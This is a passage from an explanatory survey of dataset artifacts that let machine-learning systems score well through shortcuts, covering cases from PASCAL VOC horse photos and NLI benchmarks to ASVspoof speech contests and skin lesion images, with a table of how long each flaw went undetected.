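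Later experiments suggest that the training photos mattered. For *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020), researchers trained a deep network, VGG16, on the 2007 photos and calculated a range of heat maps to allow for uncertainty about the network's weights. In the horse photo they show, the tag was highlighted even in the 5th-percentile map, which keeps only the relevance that nearly all the maps agree on. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) reports the same for two horse photos, with the rider highlighted as well.

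*Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) describes a different kind of deep system, which learns to tell unusual pictures from normal ones. The PASCAL VOC horse photos served as the unusual pictures and ImageNet photos as the normal ones. The system's heatmaps highlighted the tags in some photos and bars and fences in others. The example pictures in all three papers are enough to show that deep networks can learn the tag too, but none of the papers measures how much the tag raised the scores.

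### Did the system win competitions?

The press release from Fraunhofer HHI credits the system with several competition wins, and *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls it the winning method of the PASCAL VOC competition. The studies do not support this, because the researchers trained the Fisher vector model themselves, years after the 2007 contest, using a public software toolkit and published settings.

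A bag-of-visual-words system from the French research institute INRIA won in 2007, coming first in 19 of the 20 classes. A related INRIA system came second overall, and an entry from Xerox's European research center came third. The Xerox system did use a Fisher kernel, the technique behind Fisher vectors. It won one class and scored 75.7% on horses. The organizers found no statistically significant difference among the top six entries, so the Xerox system was a serious contender, but it was not the model in the heat maps.

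*The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge* (Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, 2015), the organizers' review of the later contests, describes the winning classification entries of 2009, 2010 and 2012 and a University of Amsterdam entry from 2011. It presents none of them as a Fisher vector model. Such models may have won contests elsewhere, which would make the press release loosely true, but the tags in the 2007 horse pictures could not have caused a win on other photos.

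It is therefore unknown whether the 2007 entries relied on the tag. They trained on the same tagged photos and used similar descriptions of patches, so some may well have learned it. The heat maps show that a competitive type of model learned the tag from the contest's data, which is worrying even without the claim about winning.

### Did nobody notice?

*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* also reports that the organizers and participants missed the tag for many years, and the 2019 study puts the delay at almost a decade. That estimate seems right for the tag itself. The detection lag, which is the time from a dataset's release to the first published demonstration of an artifact in it, was nine years, from 2007 to 2016. The organizers' 2008 slides list several known biases, such as the effect of searching by keyword, but don't mention the tag.

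Annotators had gone through every photo, and an organizer had checked the annotations, although the 2019 study suggests that people typically never look through a dataset of this size exhaustively. So people had seen the tags, but they were looking for objects from 20 classes, and a line of text in a corner was not one of them. The annotators also received the photos in random order, with horses scattered among buses and sofas. To see that the tag mattered, somebody had to notice that it appeared repeatedly with horses and hardly anywhere else.

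Some people had suspected a problem, so the wider claim that nobody did is wrong. The organizers had published evidence that the systems relied on context and had warned that the horse scores might reflect one photographer's pictures of one event. Lapuschkin and colleagues themselves note that people at the PASCAL VOC workshops had already speculated about the role of context.

Neither group of researchers identifies the source of the tag, so this photographer may not have added it. According to the 2019 study, many of the *untagged* horse photos also came from a horse show, so the gymkhana pictures could be the tagged ones, the untagged ones or some of both. If the photographer did add the tag, the organizers had found the source of the problem but missed the tag itself, which a system could learn. Otherwise, the horse photos had two separate faults, and the organizers had found only one.

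### Why the 2007 photos stayed in use

The organizers replaced all the photos in 2008, yet researchers were still testing systems on the 2007 set in 2016 and later. The retrospective suggests this was because the organizers had released the 2007 test labels after the contest, so researchers could score new systems themselves as often as they liked. From 2008 on, the organizers kept the test labels secret, and researchers had to send their answers to a server, which limited how often they could submit results for earlier years.

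Everingham and colleagues made this change partly because they had seen signs that people were adjusting their systems to the 2007 test photos and reporting only the best result. Secrecy was a reasonable defense against that, but it also made the older dataset the most convenient one to use. The photos with the known horse problem therefore remained a standard test, even though the newer photos had been collected with more care.

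The public labels also made the flaw easier to investigate. The 2016 study compared relevance inside and outside an object, which required the locations of the objects in the test photos. For the later contests, that information was secret.

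## How did language systems win tasks without reading the whole question?

Researchers needed heat maps to find the copyright tag in the PASCAL VOC horse photos. Many language tasks allow a simpler check, because each question comes in separate parts. A researcher can delete one part, train a system on the rest, and see how many questions it still gets right. This test is called a partial-input baseline. If the system does much better than guessing, the remaining text must contain clues to the answer.

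### Half of a sentence pair

In natural language inference (NLI), a system reads two sentences, the premise and the hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field," the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is certainly true (entailment), "The pets are sitting on a couch" is certainly false (contradiction), and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" could be either (neutral). A different premise could change these labels, so a system should need both sentences.

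In 2018 the most popular NLI benchmarks were SNLI and its successor, MultiNLI. SNLI came out in 2015 with more than 550,000 pairs, and MultiNLI took premises from more varied sources, such as fiction and phone calls. For both, the organizers showed crowd workers (people paid to do small tasks online) a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label.

Two research groups then trained systems on the hypotheses alone. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used a simple classifier based only on which words and pairs of neighboring words a sentence contains. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural network.

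| Benchmark | Always choosing the commonest label | Simple classifier, hypothesis only | Neural network, hypothesis only | Best system with both sentences, early 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% | 89.3% |
| MultiNLI, same sources as the training data | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% | 80.6% |
| MultiNLI, other sources | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% | 83.2% |

(The neural network's MultiNLI scores are for the development set, which developers use for tuning.)

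A program that never saw a premise could label about two thirds of SNLI correctly. Poliak and colleagues accept that this might be defensible if the program used knowledge about the world, such as which events are plausible. But many of the clues came from how crowd workers write when they have to produce a lot of sentences quickly.

Workers often wrote a true hypothesis by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", or by deleting words. In SNLI, 8.8% of the entailed hypotheses contain only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. For a neutral hypothesis, workers added a detail or purpose that the premise didn't mention, which made these sentences longer. For a contradiction, they used words such as "nobody" and "never", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" was also a clue to contradiction, probably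 because so many of the original photos showed dogs.

SNLI's organizers used the two dogs in the field as an example in their instructions to workers. The example contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose ("to catch a stick"), all of which became clues in the finished dataset. Gururangan and colleagues think the example influenced the workers. That is plausible, but they did not test it by giving other workers a different example.

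Poliak and colleagues compared ten NLI datasets and found clues in six. The hypothesis-only system made its largest relative gains over always guessing the most common label on SNLI and MultiNLI, the only two datasets whose hypotheses people had written to fit a given label. Clues also appeared in a dataset that a program had generated from templates, where the hypothesis-only system scored 86.6%, compared with 80.6% for the best published system.

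A partial-input baseline shows that the clues exist, but a system that reads both sentences may not use them. Gururangan and colleagues therefore divided the test pairs into "easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labeled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had mislabeled. The best of the three leading systems they tested scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI pairs from the same sources as the training data, it scored 87.6% and 64.1%.

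The researchers concluded that the systems relied heavily on artifacts. The drop in accuracy on the hard pairs is consistent with that, but those pairs may also be harder for other reasons. A system that had learned only the classifier's clues would have got every hard pair wrong. The leading system got 72.7% of them right, so it was clearly doing something more.

Researchers took about three years to report the problem in SNLI, but only months to report it in MultiNLI. A student had found the SNLI problem earlier in a course project that remained unpublished. Samuel Bowman, who led the creation of SNLI, helped expose its flaw by co-writing the Gururangan paper.

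Deleting the easy pairs would not have repaired the data. If an organizer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a clue for the other two labels. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), people instead wrote hypotheses to fool a current model, over three rounds. A hypothesis-only model scored 51.0%, 42.6% and 41.5% on the three rounds, much less than on the older benchmarks. But the same model given both sentences scored only 43.3% and 43.0% on the second and third rounds, so the premise barely helped it there. The new test had weaker clues and was also too hard for the models of 2019.

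### A winner that explained its shortcut

Poliak and colleagues got the idea of ignoring the context partly from the Story Cloze shared task, a contest held a year earlier. A system reads a four-sentence story and chooses between two endings. In one story, Kathy finds a great pair of shoes that cost $300 and buys them. The right ending is that she felt buyer's remorse, and the wrong one is that she hated buying shoes.

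Nasrin Mostafazadeh and colleagues had introduced the test in *A Corpus and Evaluation Framework for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (2016). They thought it safe to say that any model that scored well was showing "some level of deeper story understanding". They had reasons for confidence. The same worker wrote both endings to a story, so differences between writers' styles could not give away the answer. Other workers checked the finished stories, and nine baseline methods had scored close to chance.

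Eight teams entered the shared task in 2017. The best published result before the contest was about 60%, and a team from the University of Washington won with 75.2%. Its system combined two kinds of evidence. *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (Schwartz, Sap and colleagues, 2017) describes them in detail.

The first kind came from a language model, a program that estimates how probable a piece of text is. The team used it to calculate

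*p*(ending | story) / *p*(ending)

The ratio is the probability of the ending given the story, divided by its probability without the story. The division corrects for ordinary sentences such as "She was happy", which are fairly probable in any context. Choosing the ending with the higher ratio scored 67.7%. Without the division, the score was only 55%.

The second kind of evidence was writing style. A classifier used the length of an ending, its short sequences of words and parts of speech, and its four-character strings, but not the story. It scored 72.4% on its own.

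This is a real version of system C from the first section, which recognized horses but also used the tag. The style features added 7.5 points to the language model's score, and the team came first in the story-understanding contest. It would have come fifth with the language model alone and third with the style features alone.

The team disclosed all this in its system description, which listed the score for style features separately, and in a longer paper, which came out in February 2017, two months before the workshop, and was mostly about why those features worked. Schwartz and colleagues argue that inventing a wrong ending is a different writing task from inventing a right one, and that people's style changes with the task, somewhat as it does when they lie. Wrong endings were slightly shorter (8.47 words on average, compared with 8.75), used fewer pronouns, and more often contained negative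 words such as "hates". Having one person write both endings had removed differences between writers but not between the two tasks. At about the same time, another group independently scored 72.5% using only the endings.

So the problem went undetected for about ten months, until the winning team itself found it. The discovery did not change the ranking, and no rule required it to. The team still presented 75.2% as a new state of the art. In their overview for the *2nd Workshop on Linking Models of Lexical, Sentential and Discourse-level Semantics* (2017), the organizers praised the "unique stylistic features". They suspected that systems using such features would do worse on new stories, but left open whether the features reflected an artifact or something general about how stories end.

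Schwartz and colleagues suggested that better instructions might help. The creators of COPA, a similar test, had told writers to be brief and to avoid names and slang, and the style classifier scored only 53.2% on it. But COPA is small, and a score near chance does not prove that a dataset is clean. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2020) reports that later researchers found words in COPA's answer options that gave away the answer.

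Mostafazadeh and other creators of the test then built a replacement, described in *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test* (Sharma, Allen and colleagues, 2018). Workers wrote complete five-sentence stories. Other workers then changed the last sentence just enough to make the story nonsensical, with little freedom to alter its length or structure. The leading system at the time fell from 77.6% on the old test to 60.8% on the new one. A classifier that saw only the endings fell less, from 71.5% to 64.4%, so it beat the leading system on the new test, even though that system had read the story.

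The new version had fewer clues, but some remained. In *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction* (2019), a stronger model scored 80.6% on the old test and 69.1% on the new one when given only the endings. With the whole story, it scored 90.1% and 82.0%.

### Arguments and the word "not"

In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, a system sees a reason and a claim and must pick which of two assumptions, called warrants, connects them. In one example, the reason is that people can choose not to use Google, and the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly. The correct warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google. The alternative is that they all do, which would leave people no real choice and support the opposite claim.

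The task was part of the 2018 edition of SemEval, a yearly series of language contests. *SemEval-2018 Task 12* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2018) reports that 21 systems took part. The winner scored 71.2% and the runner-up 60.6%, and only three systems were significantly better than random guessing. People without special training averaged 79.8%, and people who already knew a lot about logic and argumentation averaged 90.9%.

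A year later, Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, tested BERT, a Google language model then setting records on many benchmarks. The best of its 20 runs reached 77%, three points below the average untrained person. The median was 71.2%, and five runs hardly learned anything. Even so, Niven and Kao found the best result suspiciously good, because the task seems to require knowledge that nobody had given the model.

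They looked for words that gave away the right warrant, and defined three measures for a cue *k*, such as the word "not", in a dataset of *n* questions:

- Applicability, *α*ₖ, is the number of questions in which *k* appears in one of the two warrants but not in the other.
- Productivity, *π*ₖ, is the share of those questions in which the warrant containing *k* is the right one.
- Coverage, *ξ*ₖ = *α*ₖ / *n*, is the share of all questions to which the cue applies.

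With two options, a cue is useful if its productivity is above 50%. In the Google question, "not" appears only in the right warrant, so the cue applies and gives the correct answer.

Across all 1,970 questions, "not" has a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61%. Its applicability is therefore about 0.64 × 1,970 ≈ 1,261 questions, and picking the warrant with "not" is right in about 0.61 × 1,261 ≈ 769 of them. A program that follows this rule and tosses a coin for the remaining questions would score

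0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5 ≈ 57%

That is better than chance but far below BERT's 77%. The rule is even weaker on the test questions alone, where coverage is 77% but productivity is only 52%, for a score of about 52%. So "not" alone cannot explain BERT's result. Niven and Kao point to many other cues, including "is", "do" and "cannot", and found that BERT, which had learned subtler combinations of cues, depended less on "not" than simpler models did.

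A partial-input baseline better shows how much all the cues together contributed to BERT's score. When BERT saw only the two warrants, without the reason or the claim, its best run reached 71%. Adding the reason raised the best score by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. Niven and Kao add these gains to the 71% to account for the full 77%. This sum is not very convincing, because it combines the best runs from separate experiments, and adding either part to the warrants lowered the median score.

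Their final experiment is much stronger. For each question, they added a second version with the opposite claim and the opposite answer. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the right warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google. Each pair of warrants now appears twice, and each warrant is right once. A system that ignores the claim picks the same warrant both times, whatever words it relies on, so it gets exactly one of the two questions right and scores 50%.

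After training on the original questions, BERT averaged 50.4% on the mirrored test, and its best run reached 53%. Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". That conclusion is fair for the 1,210 questions BERT trained on, but it doesn't show what BERT might have learned from better ones.

Benjamin Heinzerling's 2019 article in The Gradient, *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived*, called this "a textbook case of the Clever Hans effect". It does not mention that the organizers had found the cue a year earlier, as Niven and Kao acknowledge. In their report on the contest, Habernal and colleagues looked at the 32 test questions every system answered correctly and saw that the right warrant always contained a negation. In the 13 that no system solved, the negation was misleading.

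Habernal and colleagues also knew where the cue came from. Crowd workers had first written the wrong warrant, then changed it as little as possible to make the right one, often by adding "not". They proposed fixing this by doubling the test set with opposite claims and switched warrants. But they did not rescore the entries that way, and they still took the winner's 71.2% as evidence that the task was feasible.

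They also suggested that outside knowledge might be the key to the task, because the strongest systems used models trained on NLI data. The winner's model was trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, where negation was also a clue. It may have picked up some sensitivity to negation there, but neither paper tests this.

### Newer tests and contests

These results are from 2017 to 2019. Today's language models are far more capable, which also makes them better at finding clues, and people have kept building datasets that contain such clues.

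In HellaSwag, a test from 2019, a system chooses the most plausible continuation of a short text. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), a model trained on the answer options alone scored 87%. GoldenSwag, a filtered version of the test, had seemed harder to solve without the text when researchers only prompted models with the options. But a model trained on those options scored 93%, so GoldenSwag was easier to solve this way than HellaSwag.

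With current models, though, a score earned from the answer options alone is harder to interpret. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that models that reason step by step can sometimes work out the missing question from the options and then answer it, which takes skill. The audit by Balepur and colleagues separates such reasoning from shortcuts. Models scored much higher on the questions they could answer from the options alone, but slightly lower on those the audit classed as shortcuts.

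The clearest recent example from shared tasks comes from detecting machine-written text. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) examined ten collections of scientific documents, including parts of the data for contests at SemEval 2024 and at COLING 2025, a language-technology conference. They trained a simple classifier on 27 surface features, such as sentence length and the frequency of commas, capital letters and line breaks. The classifier had no information about which words a text contained, so it was an extreme partial-input baseline.

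The scores below are macro-F1, except the SemEval winner's, which is accuracy. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is close to accuracy when there are equal numbers of human and machine texts, as there are here.

| Contest data | Surface features | Surface features after removing formatting differences | Contest winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval 2024, abstracts | 0.997 | 0.729 | 0.975 |
| SemEval 2024, peer reviews | 0.941 | 0.914 | 0.975 |
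| COLING 2025, abstracts | 0.951 | 0.752 | 0.831 |
| COLING 2025, peer reviews | 0.854 | 0.839 | 0.831 |

The comparison with the winners is only rough, and the surface classifier would not necessarily have won. The winners' scores cover the whole contest, including other kinds of text, while the classifier was trained and tested on one collection at a time.

The abstracts have an obvious formatting flaw. The human ones came from a preprint server with their original line breaks, typically after about 76 characters, while the machine-written ones came straight from a language model, mostly as one long block. In the SemEval data, every human abstract contained a double space, compared with 2% of the machine-written ones. A program that checked only for a double space would be right 99% of the time. The COLING data no longer had this difference in double spaces, but 91% of the human abstracts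 still contained line breaks, compared with 26% of the machine-written ones.

In some of the other collections, human and machine texts differed mainly in word length. Voznyuk and Grabovoy regard this as a real difference in style, rather than an artifact, which a detector may legitimately use.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy also tested three public detectors, none of which had trained on these collections, by giving machine-written abstracts the line breaks and spacing of human ones without changing a word. One popular detector then reversed 42% to 58% of its correct decisions, beyond those reversed by a control edit. (The study's abstract gives this figure as 20% to 27%, which seems to be a mix-up with the average fall in the detector's score.) This detector had recognized fewer than half of the machine-written abstracts before the change. Another detector, which had been trained against a program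 that rewords text, was barely affected. Voznyuk and Grabovoy did not test the contest winners, so it is unknown whether those systems used the line breaks.

Some contestants could not have used the formatting differences, because a language model reads text only after a program called a tokenizer has cut it into pieces, and some tokenizers discard line breaks and extra spaces. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained two models on the abstracts, the one whose tokenizer kept the spacing scored at least 0.995 on each collection, while the other scored 0.69 to 0.77. But on four collections without the formatting flaw, the first model scored 0.333, which is what a detector gets by giving the same answer every time. When they removed the formatting differences before training, its score on those collections rose to 0.652.

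## Where else were such flaws found, and how long did they last?

Research on fake speech has the best-documented case of a flaw that kept coming back after people had reported it. Some companies identify callers by voice, and a fraudster can try to fool the system with a recording of the customer or with computer-generated speech. ASVspoof, a series of contests that began in 2015, compares detectors that separate genuine speech from this "spoofed" speech. In the 2017, 2019 and 2021 contests, the moments before and after the speech helped detectors tell the two apart.

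A detector scores each recording, and its user chooses a threshold above which a recording counts as genuine. Raising the threshold makes the detector accept fewer fakes but reject more genuine recordings. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the percentage of fakes accepted equals the percentage of genuine recordings rejected. A perfect detector has an EER of 0%, and guessing gives 50%.

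### Replayed recordings

The 2017 contest was about detecting replayed speech. Volunteers had made the genuine recordings by speaking short phrases into their phones. To make the spoofed ones, people played these recordings through loudspeakers and recorded them again. Some of the originals contained stretches of digital silence, stored as zeros. Playing and re-recording always adds a little noise, so the zeros disappeared from the replays, and a detector could recognize some genuine recordings by their zeros alone.

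After the contest, researchers at three laboratories in Brazil, Switzerland and Britain told the organizers about the zeros. The organizers released a corrected dataset in February 2018. Delgado, Todisco and colleagues explain in *ASVspoof 2017 Version 2.0* that the zeros affected few recordings but might still have influenced the results.

The correction was incomplete. Bhusan Chettri, one of the researchers who had reported the problem, went through all 4,724 training and development recordings of the new version with two colleagues. Chettri, Benetos and Sturm (2020), in *Dataset artefacts in anti-spoofing systems*, report that 19% of the genuine training recordings still began with more than 10 milliseconds of zeros, while none of the replays did. They also found two other cues:

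- A click at the start occurred in 36% of the genuine training recordings and 2% of the replays.
- A telephone key tone occurred near the start of 46% of the training replays and in no genuine recording. The people making the replays had joined many recordings together, with a tone to mark each boundary, and some of the tone remained when they cut them apart again.

The three researchers then tested whether detectors used these cues. One of their five detectors was a neural network adapted from the contest's best system. They cut the first tenth of a second from genuine test recordings that began with a click and that the network had accepted, and it then rejected 23% of them. When they added a click to the replays that the network had correctly rejected, it accepted 4,909 of them, equal to about 41% of all replays in the test set.

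Removing the key tones, however, reversed each detector's decision on at most three of the roughly 140 altered replays. The detectors had hardly learned to use the tones, although a person would probably notice a key tone sooner than a click.

The network did not depend entirely on the accidental sounds. When the researchers removed everything before and after the speech and retrained it, its equal error rate on the test data rose from 10.7% to 14.6%.

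More than 60 papers had used the 2017 data by then, and Chettri and colleagues write that none had tried to explain why the detectors seemed to work. One team had reported an EER of 0% on the original version, although the problem with the zeros was already well known.

In 2019 the contest had one track for computer-generated speech and another for replays. Chettri, now with a larger group, came third in the computer-generated speech track. In *Ensemble Models for Spoofing Detection in Automatic Speaker Verification*, Chettri, Stoller and colleagues (2019) describe an odd result from the replay track: a network given only the last four seconds of each recording had an EER of 5.98% on the development data, while the same design given only the first four seconds had 10.77%.

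They looked at recordings about which the better network was very confident, and found that the replays tended to end with longer silences. In 2017 digital silence had been a sign of genuine speech, but now it was a sign of a replay. They tested the network, and two detectors adapted from the organizers' own baseline systems, with and without these final silences:

| Training recordings | Test recordings | Network | First baseline | Second baseline |
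|---|---|---|---|---|
| With silence | With silence | 5.98% | 9.18% | 10.06% |
| With silence | Without silence | 19.8% | 13.27% | 15.59% |
| Without silence | With silence | 11.20% | 54.76% | 57.98% |
| Without silence | Without silence | 12.85% | 41.09% | 58.71% |

The paper's abstract reports that the network's EER rose from 5.98% to 19.8%, which shows how much the network relied on the silences. The rise overstates how much easier the silences made the task, because the network had never trained on recordings without them. When the silences were removed from both training and test recordings, its EER was 12.85%, about twice the original figure. The baselines did far worse under those conditions, and one was worse than guessing.

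Chettri and colleagues reported the silences to the organizers the same year, and pointed out that the 2017 data had had a similar problem.

### Computer-generated speech

The other track of the 2019 contest had a silence problem too. Two years later, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) reported in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* that the genuine recordings had much longer silences at the start and end than most of the fakes.

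Genuine recordings contain more silence than most text-to-speech output because people usually leave a moment before the first word and after the last. A text-to-speech program starts from a written sentence, which contains no such pauses, and its developers have often trimmed the silences from its training recordings. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*, found that silence made up about 40% of an average genuine recording in the training and development data, but much less of the output of most text-to-speech programs. The contest also included voice conversion, which changes one person's recorded voice into another's. These fakes kept the silences of the original recording, so the length of the silences did little to identify them as fake.

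Müller and colleagues trained a small network on only the length of each recording's opening silence. Its equal error rate (EER) was 31.1% on the development data, which contestants used for tuning, and 15.1% on the test data, so the cue worked better on the test set. The organizers had put new speech generators into the test set, which is a sensible way to test whether detectors can handle unfamiliar fakes. But more of the new generators produced very short silences, so a detector that relied on silence length could appear to have learned something general.

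They also trained three larger networks on the sound itself. With the silences left in, the EERs were 5.9%, 7.5% and 8.3%. When the researchers trimmed the silences, the EERs rose to between 26% and 27%, so all three networks did worse than the small one given only the length of the opening silence. A fourth system, RawNet2, had been an official baseline for the 2021 contest. Its EER rose from 3.6% to 15.5% when it was trained on trimmed recordings.

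Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, point out that Müller and colleagues do not state whether they also trimmed RawNet2's test recordings. If they did not, some of RawNet2's new errors may have come from the mismatch between training and test recordings. The results for the three other networks are better evidence, because each was trained and tested under the same conditions.

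Using silence is not always a flaw. A real pause contains breathing, room noise and faint lip sounds, which a speech generator may imitate badly, and Müller and colleagues accept these as legitimate evidence. Relying on how long a pause lasts is a flaw, because a fraudster can change the length in any audio editor without making the voice more convincing.

### What the organizers changed

By 2021 the organizers knew detectors might be relying on silence. For all three tasks in that year's contest, they prepared hidden sets of test recordings, using a program to remove the parts without speech. According to *ASVspoof 2021* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), contestants scored these recordings along with the rest without knowing they were there. The top ten systems in each task did worse on them. In the two tasks with computer-generated speech, the drop was largest for text-to-speech fakes,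 as expected if the systems were using the length of the silences.

This intervention test was well designed, but the organizers did not count the hidden recordings in the rankings, and the ranked recordings still contained the cue. In July 2021 Müller and colleagues submitted the scores of their silence-only network to the contest's website. The network reached equal error rates of 19.9% and 17.4% on the preliminary data for the two tasks. The rules also required contestants in these tasks to train on speech from the 2019 contest, which contained the same cue.

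One task, on deepfakes, accidentally provided a second test. Its preliminary data came from the same source as the 2019 recordings, and 23 of 33 systems had EERs below 10% on it. For the final evaluation, the organizers added recordings from two voice conversion contests held in 2018 and 2020. Every system then had an EER above 15%.

Liu and colleagues traced much of the increase to the new genuine recordings, which contained less silence. They split the results by where the genuine recordings came from, and compared the winner with a rule that looked only at the share of silence in each recording:

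| Source of the genuine recordings | Winner's EER | EER using only the share of silence |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 ASVspoof data | 0.55% | 10.36% |
| 2018 voice conversion contest | 23.39% | 44.17% |
| 2020 voice conversion contest | 16.98% | 51.14% |
| All three | 15.63% | 37.59% |

(The silence figures are for uncompressed recordings only, while the winner's cover all kinds of compression.)

The winner made almost no mistakes as long as the genuine speech came from the familiar source. The organizers wrote that it "would not be a surprise" if the systems had partly learned to recognize genuine speech by its silences. The table supports this, though the new recordings also had different speakers and recording conditions. The winner must also have learned other things, since its EER was 17% on the 2020 recordings, where the silence rule was no better than guessing.

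For the next contest, ASVspoof 5 in 2024, the organizers dealt with the cue in the ranked data. Müller joined the large group that built the dataset. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026), in *ASVspoof 5*, examined five properties that might separate genuine from fake speech by accident: the loudest point in the recording, the silence at each end, the total length and the average energy. They then processed both kinds of recording in the same way:

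1. Scale the recording so that its loudest point has a fixed value.
2. Cut the opening and closing silences at random points.
3. Draw a length between 4 and 10 seconds at random, and keep a continuous piece of that length.

Afterwards, the five properties had nearly the same distribution in genuine and fake test recordings. The organizers processed the development data the same way, but deliberately left the training data unchanged. A system could still learn the old cues from the training data, but those cues would no longer help it in the contest. This gave contestants a reason to look for such cues and avoid them.

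Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, confirmed the improvement. They measured how well properties of silence separated the two classes in each contest's test data, and found that the separation was strong in 2019, weaker in 2021 and almost gone in ASVspoof 5. They also warn that adding the ASVspoof 5 training data to the 2019 data strengthens the bias in the combined training set, so developers who simply collect more data may make the problem worse.

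Other simple cues remained. In *Easy, Interpretable, Effective*, Pascu, Oneată and colleagues (2024) found that one speech generator in ASVspoof 5 produced unvoiced stretches, which include sounds such as "s" and "f", about half as long as those in human speech. A rule based on this measurement alone had an EER of 10.3% for that generator. Similarly simple measurements gave an average EER of 15.7% across all the generators. Pascu and colleagues suggest that these cues may be fingerprints of particular generators. It is debatable whether using them is a flaw, because they are part of the fake speech itself, but a detector that had memorized them could fail when a fraudster switched to a new generator.

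The silence cue also appeared in data that other groups had collected. *Circumventing Shortcuts in Audio-visual Deepfake Detection Datasets with Unsupervised Learning* reports that fake videos in two of the most widely used collections begin with a very short silence, which separates them from real ones almost perfectly. One of these collections is FakeAVCeleb, where *DeepFake Doctor* (2025) found the silence in every type of fake that included fake audio. This reversed the pattern in the 2019 ASVspoof data, where a long opening silence had suggested genuine speech. A developer who knew only the ASVspoof case and checked for fakes with missing silences would have been looking for the wrong cue.

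### Network attacks, music and skin lesions

In 1998 and 1999, DARPA, which had sponsored the early speech contests, also sponsored evaluations of programs that detect attacks on computer networks. Real network traffic contains private messages, so MIT's Lincoln Laboratory simulated the traffic of an air force base and staged attacks on it. In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), John McHugh objected that nobody had shown that the simulated traffic resembled real traffic.

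In *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data for Network Anomaly Detection* (2003), Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan compared the simulated traffic in that data with real traffic from a university server and found specific differences. One was in a counter that every internet packet carries and each router reduces by one. In most of the ordinary simulated traffic, this counter stood at 127 or 254, while the values 126 and 253 occurred only in attacks. Computers often start the counter at 128 or 255, so the attack packets had probably passed through one more router. A detector could therefore catch these attacks from the counter alone. When Mahoney and Chan mixed real traffic into the data, the five detectors they tested caught fewer attacks, but for more plausible reasons.

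The KDD Cup of 1999 used a version of the 1998 data that summarized each connection in 41 features. This version left out the packet counter but had a different flaw. In *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set*, Mahbod Tavallaee and colleagues (2009) found that 78% of the training records and 75% of the test records were repeats. Some attacks flood a network with almost identical connections, so a system that recognized one of them got credit for every repeat. When the researchers trained 21 classifiers, all 21 correctly classified the same 86% of the test records. The repeats left few records on which a better system could distinguish itself, though they did not reveal the answers as an artifact does.

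GTZAN, a collection of 1,000 half-minute excerpts in ten genres from about 2002, was the most popular test of genre recognition in music research. It was a shared benchmark rather than an organized contest. For *An Analysis of the GTZAN Music Genre Dataset*, Bob Sturm (2012) identified the recordings and listened to them. About one excerpt in twenty was an exact copy of another, and about one in ten had a doubtful label. All 100 blues excerpts came from nine artists, so a program could do well on blues by learning how those artists' records sounded.

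In *The GTZAN Dataset* (2013), Sturm found that at least 100 published works had used the collection, with few signs that their authors knew of its faults. The faults affected the five systems he studied differently, which contradicts the common defense that they affect all systems equally and so leave comparisons fair. Sturm calls a Clever Hans predictor a "horse", and he later applied the idea to fake speech as a co-author of both of Chettri's studies.

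The skin lesion case most closely resembles the partial-input baselines in language research. Since 2016, the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) has held contests in which systems diagnose moles and other skin lesions, including melanoma, from photographs. Alceu Bissoto and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, covered each lesion with a black box and trained a network on what was left. In the most extreme version, the box hid at least 70% of the picture, and the network still did better than a published benchmark based on dermatologists' performance.

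That comparison shows that the surroundings of a lesion contained information about the diagnosis, but this experiment alone does not show which cue the network used. Photographs of this kind often include rulers, ink marks, hair or dark corners, and doctors may photograph suspicious lesions differently from harmless ones. The comparison does not show that the network could replace a dermatologist, because the doctors had judged different pictures.

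### How long the flaws lasted

The table gives the detection lag for the main cases, in order of release. A dash means that there is no known earlier suspicion.

| Dataset and fault | Release | First suspicion | Demonstration | Method of discovery | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA 1999, packet counter | 1999 | 2000 | 2003 | Comparison with real traffic | 4 years |
| KDD Cup 1999, repeated records | 1999 | 2000, about the simulation | 2009 | Counting repeats | At most 10 years |
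| GTZAN, copies and few artists | 2002 | Few signs of any | 2012 | Identifying the recordings and listening | 10 years |
| PASCAL VOC, photographer's tag | 2007 | By 2010, about one photographer | 2016 | Heat maps, then removing the tag | 9 years |
| RVL-CDIP, stamped codes | 2015 | – | 2026 | Classifier given only the codes, then painting over them | 11 years |
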